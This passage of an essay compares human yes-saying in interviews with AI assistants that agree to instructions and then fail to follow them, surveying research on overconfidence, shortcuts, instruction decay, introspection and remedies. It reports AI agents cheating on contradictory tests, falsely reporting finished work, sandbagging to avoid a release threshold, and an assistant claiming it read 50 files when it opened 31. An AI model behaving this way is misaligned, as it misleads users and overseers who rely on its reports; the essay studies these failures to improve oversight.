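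Stating these facts helped the small models only when they had no tools, and a quarter of their replies still failed. Missing information was probably only one cause, since it doesn't explain why a model would promise a reminder just after reading that it can't act between messages.

A model can also say yes because it overestimates its abilities. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at various tasks. All of them were overconfident, though most of their predictions were better than chance. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks. The models chose which tasks to attempt in ways that were roughly sensible given their own estimates, so they weren't giving those estimates just to be polite. A yes based on such an estimate is more like Ms C's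 sincere mistake about her blood results than gratuitous concurrence.

### Taking the easier route

Krosnick argued that people agree with survey statements partly because careful thought is tiring. Models don't tire, but an AI agent can often produce an acceptable-looking result in fewer steps than the user asked for. The models in Shin's study took this kind of shortcut when they had a batch tool, but without one they mostly read the files one at a time, as asked.

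In another 120 sessions, Shin varied whether the batch tool was honest or deceptive. This had no detectable effect on how often the models used it. A person who cuts corners sensibly would be more careful with a tool once they noticed it gave wrong results, but the models may not have noticed.

Other results fit the human theory badly. Under that theory, a deadline should encourage shortcuts, but here it discouraged them. The models also readily did extra work when it consisted of writing down reasons. Shin's explanation, that training rewards visible text, fits this result better than a general preference for less work does. A researcher could test the two explanations by offering a batch tool that takes more steps than opening the files, because a model that still chose the tool would not be saving effort.

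### Losing the instruction

A suspect may start saying yes late in a long interview because he wants to leave. Models can also change their behavior over a long task. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports that the odds of a coding agent following an instruction fell by about 5.6% with each further function it wrote, which would reduce a 90% chance to about 89.5%. The decline was uneven, and in runs with any failure, the first typically came at the fourth function. After that first failure, the agents still followed the instruction 55% of the time, so they hadn't simply lost the instruction.

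Researchers disagree about which instructions models are most likely to break. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that over a long conversation, models became less likely to obey rules against doing something but kept following rules to do something. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found nearly the opposite within a single reply, where models almost always obeyed a ban on commas but often failed to end with a set phrase.

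Both results make sense if a model keeps following an instruction for as long as something nearby keeps it relevant. An agent that has just added a required line can copy its own example, but leaving out a bullet point gives it nothing to copy. An instruction about the last sentence becomes relevant only after hundreds of words about something else. Making instructions more prominent recovered 13 to 21 percentage points of compliance when the model also had a long text to deal with, so the loss is at least partly reversible.

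But *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) points out that a model can also repeat an instruction correctly and still break it. None of this explains why the model said yes in the first place, because it did so before the decline. A model would resemble the exhausted suspect if it accepted more false suggestions late in a session than early on.

### From a yes to an action

Someone who promises to take a tablet at nine has to remember to take it then. Psychologists call this prospective memory, and people often fail at it. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) cites an estimate that these failures account for about half of everyday forgetting.

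Liu and Gabriel adapted a psychological test of this ability for models. At each of 80 steps in a simulated week, the agent chooses an ordinary activity, such as pouring coffee, and decides whether any outstanding task is due. For example, it may have to take asthma medicine at 21:00, or book an appointment when a slot opens, which it discovers only by checking. The best score was 65.1%, on a measure that penalises both missed actions and actions at the wrong time. Agents that kept a written to-do list scored 62.8% and had the fewest false alarms among the competitive methods.

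This test doesn't show whether a model's own promise affects what it does later, because the scenario supplied the tasks. For a language model, an earlier yes is just more text to process when it continues. *From Apology to Action* (2026) prints exchanges from repeated games in which Gemini promised to cooperate and did, while Claude proposed cooperation and then defected. These are selected examples and don't show how often either happens. In another exchange, Claude described the uncooperative move as cooperation, so some broken promises may be mistakes about what the options mean.

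A researcher could test whether the yes has any effect by replacing it. Suppose the auditor's assistant has written, "Yes, I will read each file individually." The researcher changes this to "I'll check the files" and lets the assistant continue. If it opens the files one at a time just as often as it did after the original reply, the promise had no effect on its work.

### Is there anything for the yes to misreport?

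If the young man in the police station says yes to please the officer, he misreports something he knows. The assistant may have no settled intention when it writes yes, so its answer may not misreport anything.

The assistant's internal state may already favour the batch tool when it agrees to open each file, which would be something like the young man's private knowledge. Or the state may at first favour opening the files and later change, as when a patient sincerely agrees to take her tablets and then forgets. It's also possible that nothing in the model determines which it will do until it has to call a tool. The promise and the action log would be the same in all three cases.

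Models occasionally leave written evidence of a contrary plan, as in the private plans from *When Agents Lie*. When they don't, researchers have to test more indirectly what a model can report about itself.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour. For example, they measured how often Llama 3.3 70B abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, in each of a range of academic subjects. When they described the situation to the model and asked how often it would do this, it predicted 0% for every subject.

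They did the same with nine sets of tests and twelve models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. Predictions from a description had an average correlation of only 0.04 with what the models did. Showing a model the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. When the researchers instead asked the model what "capable AI agents in general" would do on the same questions, its answers had a correlation of 0.28 with its own behaviour. The average of other models' predictions about themselves had a higher correlation with that behaviour, at 0.35.

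The models' statements about themselves were therefore mostly about AI assistants in general. They were also flattering, since on tests where a high rate was harmful, models working from a description estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

These results don't prove that a model has no idea what it is about to do. Predicting a rate across many situations is harder than predicting the next action, and most people couldn't say how often they give in to an objection about chemistry. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run of a model contains such a rate. They acknowledge that their experiments can't fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting, the distinction that matters most for the comparison with the young man.

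Some evidence suggests that models have access to information about themselves that outsiders lack. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. However, when Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the training also changed how they behaved, so each model partly described its behaviour before the training. The overview calls the overall evidence mixed.

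People also lack full access to their own mental processes. In experiments from 1977, Nisbett and Wilson found that people confidently gave reasons for their choices that weren't the real causes. But people who are wrong about why they did something, such as going to the shop, can still remember doing it.

### Reporting an internal state

Researchers can test self-reports more directly by changing something inside a model and asking about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the internal activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produced in Claude models. Lindsey then added that pattern during another conversation and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey added the pattern at a suitable strength and in a suitable part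 of the model.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing intention. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply, where it made no sense, and the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the internal pattern for bread before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. It seems to have used information about its earlier state as well as the written text. But the experiment tested only a single word already in the conversation, and the auditor needs to know about fifty files that the assistant hasn't opened yet.

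One objection to the first experiment is that the added pattern might make a model say yes to anything. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found this in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The model seemed to detect injections with up to 97.3% accuracy, but the same injections pushed it just as strongly towards answering yes to "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?"

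The model was then asked which of ten sentences contained the injected thought. A general push towards yes can't help with this question, but the model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. So it did have some access to the change, and the yes/no question was a bad way to measure it.

It's less clear how far the objection applies elsewhere. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found the same problem in small models but suggests that large ones may not have it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), injections caused no general bias towards yes on factual questions but produced many more yeses to absurd questions closer to the subject. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that injections also shifted answers to factual questions that the model often gets wrong, sometimes more than they shifted answers about injected thoughts.

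Macar and colleagues have the best reply to the idea that detection is just a push towards yes. They took pairs of concepts that the model detected easily, and added the difference between the two patterns, first in one direction and then in reverse. Both directions triggered a detection in 23.3% of pairs. If detection were just a push along a single line towards yes, reversing the difference should have pushed the model towards no.

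Some models can therefore sometimes report a change in their current state, but this doesn't show that a model has an intention when it promises to do something. To test for an intention, researchers could record the assistant's internal activity as it writes "yes" in many sessions, and see whether that activity predicts its choice of tool better than the instructions alone do. If so, they could alter the activity and check whether the choice changes.

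The result would matter to the auditor as well as to philosophers. A kinder officer may get the truth out of the young man because he knows it, but no way of questioning the assistant can reveal a plan it doesn't yet have.

### How close each analogy is

Of the human causes, the form of the question carries over best to models, because it depends least on the answerer's inner workings. Like people, the Claude models responded strongly to the wording of negative questions, and Hahami's model gave much more informative answers when it had to choose a sentence.

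In the table, a strong analogy means that similar changes affect people and models in similar ways. A partial analogy means that the change affects models, but it differs from the human cause in an important way or its effect has another good explanation. A weak analogy has little evidence for it or some evidence against it. An untested analogy is one for which no one has run the experiment that would show whether it holds.

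| Human cause | Counterpart in models | Verdict | Experiment that would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form of the question | Yes/no and leading questions | Strong | Ask about the same job with a yes/no question and an open one, and check both answers against the action log |
| Keeping talk smooth | Preference training; imitation of cooperative dialogue | Partial | Train copies of one model on choices that differ only in how much they favour agreement, and compare their empty promises with those of an untrained copy |
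| Uncertainty, trust and expectation | Inconsistent answers before the user gives an opinion; signs of what the user wants to hear | Partial | Vary the user's apparent wishes separately on questions the model answers consistently and questions it doesn't |
| Not understanding the words | Not being told its tools and running conditions | Partial | Give the model a true description of its situation, a false one or none, and see whether its promises follow the description |
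| Least effort | A shortcut that takes fewer steps | Partial | Offer a batch tool that takes more steps than opening the files |
| The questioner's power | A request from someone senior | Weak | Have a trainee and a director make the same request, and measure agreement and action separately |
| Wanting a long interview to end | Losing an instruction during a long task | Untested | Make the same false suggestion early and late in a session |
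| Agreeing sincerely but not acting later | No reliable link between an early yes and later actions | Untested | Delete or replace the model's yes before it starts work |
| Privately knowing better | An internal state that conflicts with the yes | Untested | Test whether internal activity during the yes predicts, and can change, which tool the model uses |

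## Which interviewing remedies carry over to models?

A police officer who asks a better question can change how someone describes a past event, but not the event itself. A better-worded instruction to an AI assistant may change both what it says and what it does next. A remedy for models can therefore improve the assistant's reply, improve its work, or only show the user that the reply doesn't match the work.

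### Turning a statement into a question

Good interviewers avoid suggesting the answer they expect. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested a similar approach with AI models. They wrote 40 yes/no questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements. Some statements just made the claim or its opposite, and others began with "I believe" or "I am convinced".

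GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to each version ten times, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded all the replies for sycophancy. Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Scores also rose as the user sounded more certain.

The researchers then told models to rewrite a user's statement as a question before answering it. They compared this with telling models to answer "without being sycophantic". They estimated that telling models not to be sycophantic cut the odds of a reply scoring above any given level of sycophancy by a factor of about 1.9. Rewriting the statement cut the odds by a factor of 2.6, or 5.4 when a separate model did the rewriting and passed on only the question.

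Some of this improvement is almost automatic, because a model can't flatter an opinion it never sees. The questions had no right answers, so the study doesn't show that the replies became more accurate. The remedy requires an extra sentence in each reply or an extra call to a model. Dubois and colleagues warn that rewriting could also change the user's meaning or remove reassurance that someone needed.

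Telling a model not to be sycophantic can bias it against the user. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged disputes in which one party was the user. The instruction made GPT-4.1 favour the other party, while a small Qwen model kept siding with the user.

Users who want a neutral answer need to leave out their own preference, and dropping "right?" isn't enough. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 choices with no correct answer, such as whether to call a cat Luna or Willow. On average, agreement was 7 points lower for "Luna is the better choice, right?" than for "Is Luna the better choice?" Claude Opus 4.6 said yes to 70% of the neutral questions, 28% of those ending in "right?" and 90% of those ending in "maybe?" But when the user wrote "I've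 settled on Luna" before the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 points.

An interviewer can't assume that the same wording affects people and models in the same way. A barrister's "wasn't it?" pushes many witnesses towards yes, but many newer models are more likely to say no when asked "right?". Parikh also couldn't distinguish a no from a refusal to choose, so some of the apparent resistance may be models declining to rank two acceptable options, such as names for a cat.

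### Restating the instruction

In teach-back, a patient explains an instruction in her own words. Models do this very well, partly because the instruction is usually still in the text they are processing.

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models research briefs containing strict requirements, such as limits on resources. Over several turns, a simulated user asked for changes such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to restate the requirements. The final restatements were 97.3% accurate on average.

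Models often restated the requirements correctly but stretched or broke at least one in the final proposal. The share of runs where this happened ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, and from 42.1% to 98.7% with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 classed most of these departures as stretches, and a user who keeps asking for more components has arguably invited some stretching. But human raters who didn't know which model or condition they were rating found an outright violation in 36.6% of the runs they checked with this pressure, compared with 7.7% when the model wrote the proposal in one go.

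Kruthof also had models review the brief twice during the conversation. Failures fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for one Qwen model and from 98.7% to 86.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but barely changed for Llama or two Gemini models. So restating an instruction can improve the work, but not reliably.

The models' own checklists were even less useful. Kruthof identified 229 cases in which a model departed from a requirement on its final checklist. The model marked the requirement as met in 223 of these cases and never flagged a breach. If an auditor asks a model for a tick beside each of 50 files, the model may tick all 50 even when some of the ticks are wrong.

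Agents also restate rules immediately before breaking them. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tests agents in simulated workplaces. In 87 of the 98 violations the researchers examined, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. One agent noted that the documentation allowed a procedure only for payments a bank had returned, then used it for something else. Because the sample includes only violations, it can't show whether writing down a rule makes agents less likely to break it. To test that, researchers would need to ask for a restatement in a random half of the runs and compare how often agents broke the rule.

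A plan may help more than a restatement because it breaks the instruction into steps. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four models and eight variations of a plan. Agents solved more problems when they received the standard plan, and periodic reminders could help them follow it. Agents given a poor plan did worse than agents given none. The researchers supplied these plans, so the results don't show that an agent benefits from writing its own.

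### Saying exactly what counts as done

Doctors and police officers can reduce misunderstanding by using plainer words. A user instructing an AI agent can also state the agent's limits and what the finished job must look like. Tang and colleagues tried stating the limits, with mixed results.

Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, asked agents built on seven models to copy a file to another storage site and confirm that it had arrived. A separate program checked the site every three seconds until a 30-second deadline. With the ordinary request, agents missed the deadline in 23 of 56 runs. When the researchers also gave the agents the exact condition for success, the deadline, and an instruction to keep checking, the agents missed it in 8.

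In six of those eight runs, the agent still reported that it had finished. The clearer request greatly improved the work, but the agent's reports of finishing were still unreliable when the work had failed.

The experiment also shows why a log of successful tool calls may not be enough to confirm that a task was done. Some models gave the site's display name where the service needed an internal code. The service accepted the request, but no file moved. In other runs, the researchers held back the agent's report until the separate program had found the file. If the agent had used the wrong code, they gave it the right one and sent it back to try again. Every copying task in these runs succeeded, except where the researchers had deliberately slowed the transfer.

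The wording of standing instructions also matters, at least for some models. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested rules in the kind of file developers write to guide coding agents. Claude Opus 5 followed 78.0% of rules worded as direct instructions but 64.2% of those worded as conditions, perhaps because a conditional rule leaves the agent to decide whether it applies. Adding a reason to a direct instruction made no difference. Another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, followed fewer than 1.5% of the rules regardless of wording.

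### Permission to stop

Interviewers tell witnesses that "no" and "I don't know" are good answers. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested a similar permission on coding agents, using programming tasks altered so that the tests contradicted the written specification. An agent could pass only by breaking the specification, so every pass counted as cheating.

On a set of short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% of the time with a stricter one, which told it to stop if it found a faulty test, explain the fault, and not adapt its code to pass the test. The stricter prompt combined permission to stop with a ban on cheating, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

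A second experiment comes closer to doing so. On harder tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time even with a strict prompt. When the researchers let agents end the run by submitting a phrase that asked for human help, GPT-5's rate fell to 9%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

Ending a run early also gives an agent fewer chances to cheat. But across all the models, allowing repeated attempts had raised cheating only from 33% to 38%, so having fewer chances probably explains little of GPT-5's improvement. The permission also caused a fairly small drop in performance on ordinary tasks. Permission can do more harm elsewhere, as with Tang and colleagues' instruction card, which made models decline many requests they could have carried out.

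Developers' published standards also favour declining openly. In the constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to be open about declining and not to pass off deliberately weaker work as its best. Claude may also simply report that it can't see a way to do a task as specified. In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), OpenAI says it wants its models to obey instructions and policies, such as its Model Spec, and to report truthfully on their actions. The results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 show that the companies' models can fall well short of these standards.

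### Asking for a confession

An agent that has taken a shortcut may still admit it. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and this reward never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore get additional reward for admitting it without losing any reward for the answer.

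In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, which could fool a judge that was bad at counting. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that fools the judge by cheating shouldn't also lie in its confession. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of passing by cheating. Cheating earns more reward on average. Lying in the confession might also work half the time, but if the model shows exactly how it cheated, a judge can easily check that. Honesty in the confession earns more reward as long as the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time.

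This argument holds only if the model can detect that it broke an instruction. OpenAI reports that nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous.

OpenAI puts the chance that the model broke an instruction and didn't confess at 4.4% across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. As worded, this figure is a share of all replies, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. The model would have failed to confess 8.8% of its breaches if it broke instructions in half of its replies, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

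Training mostly helped when something had gone wrong. According to Barak and colleagues, the model became more likely to state plainly that it had failed, where before it might have said it was unsure. Results got worse on one test, which examined whether a model deliberately answers badly to avoid a rule that would stop its release if it scored above 50%. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid the rule.

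Confessions don't stop a model from breaking instructions. Training a model to confess could in principle also affect its ordinary work, because it changes the same model that writes the main answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporting in an add-on that is switched off while the model does its main task.

Asking models what they did can help, even without special training. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that Claude models admitted all 55 cases of cheating on impossible coding tasks when asked for a final report. Sonnet and Opus were responsible for 52 of those cases and had mentioned none of them while working.

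Other agents disclose less in their reports. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), three models clearly explained the conflict between the specification and the tests in only 72 of the 264 runs in which they cheated. In some of the other runs, they reported that all the tests passed, which was true only because they had cheated.

A report that doesn't mention a faulty test is some evidence that the agent cheated. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers 44 model versions, estimates that about 51% of reports after cheating mentioned the faulty test, compared with 83% of reports from honest runs. If a user initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent cheated, a report that leaves out the fault should raise her estimate to about 74%, while one that mentions it should lower her estimate only to about 38%.

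### Confessions that follow the question

A leading question can also produce a false confession from a model. In 2025 Eleos AI, which studies the possible welfare of AI systems, interviewed Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic's welfare assessment. Eleos found that the model's answers about its own consciousness depended heavily on how the interviewer framed the question.

The problem is easier to measure with faults that researchers have deliberately trained into some models and not others. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested models with 40 questions about each of several traits they had not been trained to have. Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four traits, including inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions may have been partly true, since ordinary language models sometimes invent citations.

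*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reproduces a more elaborate false confession from a comparison model with no hidden fault. The model described specific, sinister-sounding goals, and their details largely followed the question.

A researcher who asks only a suspect model questions that assume a breach might mistake its confession for evidence of one. She should ask an unaltered model the same questions to see how often it confesses too. She could also avoid assuming a breach by asking the model, as OpenAI does, to list its instructions and say whether it followed each one.

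### Which remedies improve the work

| Interviewing method | Closest test on models | What it improved | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not suggesting an answer | Rewriting a statement as a question | The reply | An extra sentence or model call; sometimes less reassurance |
| Teach-back | Going back over the brief | The work, in some models | Extra turns |
| Plainer explanation | Stating the exact condition for success | The work, though most remaining failures came with a false report | Someone has to define "done" |
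| Saying that "no" is acceptable | A way to stop and ask for human help | The work, mainly in OpenAI's models | Slightly worse results on ordinary tasks |
| Asking for an account afterwards | Confessions and final reports | What the user learns about the work | Extra training or an extra output |
| Checking elsewhere | The action log, or a direct check of the result | What the user learns, and the work if someone sends the agent back | Access and time |

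The two remedies that most affected the agent's work gave it something to use while working, either a precise target or a way out. The evidence for rewriting statements as questions covers only what models write, so it gives little reason to expect that such rewording will make an agent open more files.

### Fifty files

Suppose an auditor wants an assistant to read 50 files one at a time. If she asks, "You'll read each one, won't you?", it will probably say yes. She learns very little from this answer, because Shin's models nearly always agreed whether or not they went on to follow the instruction.

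She could write this instead:

> "You have one tool that opens a single file and another that summarises many at once. Use only the first. The job is finished when you have opened all 50 files separately. Before you start, list your steps and anything that might prevent you from finishing. If you can't do it this way, stop and tell me which files are left."

Judging by the file-copying experiment, the description of the tools and the finishing condition should help most. The request for steps is a weaker safeguard because a model can write a perfect list and ignore it. But the question about obstacles may reveal a problem she can fix, such as a folder the assistant has no permission to open. The last sentence makes an incomplete job acceptable. If she controls the software, she should also remove the batch tool. In Shin's experiments, removing it worked better than trusting the models not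 to use it.

The assistant later reports that it has read all 50 files. Suppose its reports are as reliable as those in Smyth and colleagues' review tasks, and that agents in those tasks always said so when they had touched every file. The auditor should then raise their estimate that the review was complete from about 32% to about 47%.

So she opens the action log. It contains 50 calls to the tool that opens a single file, the number she expected, but 20 of them opened the same file. The assistant opened only 31 of the 50 files, so its coverage is 62%, whatever the assistant claimed in its reply. If it had put the other 19 through the batch tool, it would have processed every file, but its coverage by the method she asked for would still be 62%.

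The log also can't show whether the assistant made proper use of the files it opened. To test that, she can pick a few of the 31 files, ask for a detail from each that appears in no other file, and check the answers herself. This is closer to good teach-back than asking the assistant to repeat her instruction, because she is testing the work against answers she knows.

She still needs the other 19 files read. Asking "Did you miss any?" would invite another one-word answer. She has the file names from the log, so she can list them and ask the assistant to open each one. A single correction was enough in Shin's experiment, but she should check the log again before relying on the result.
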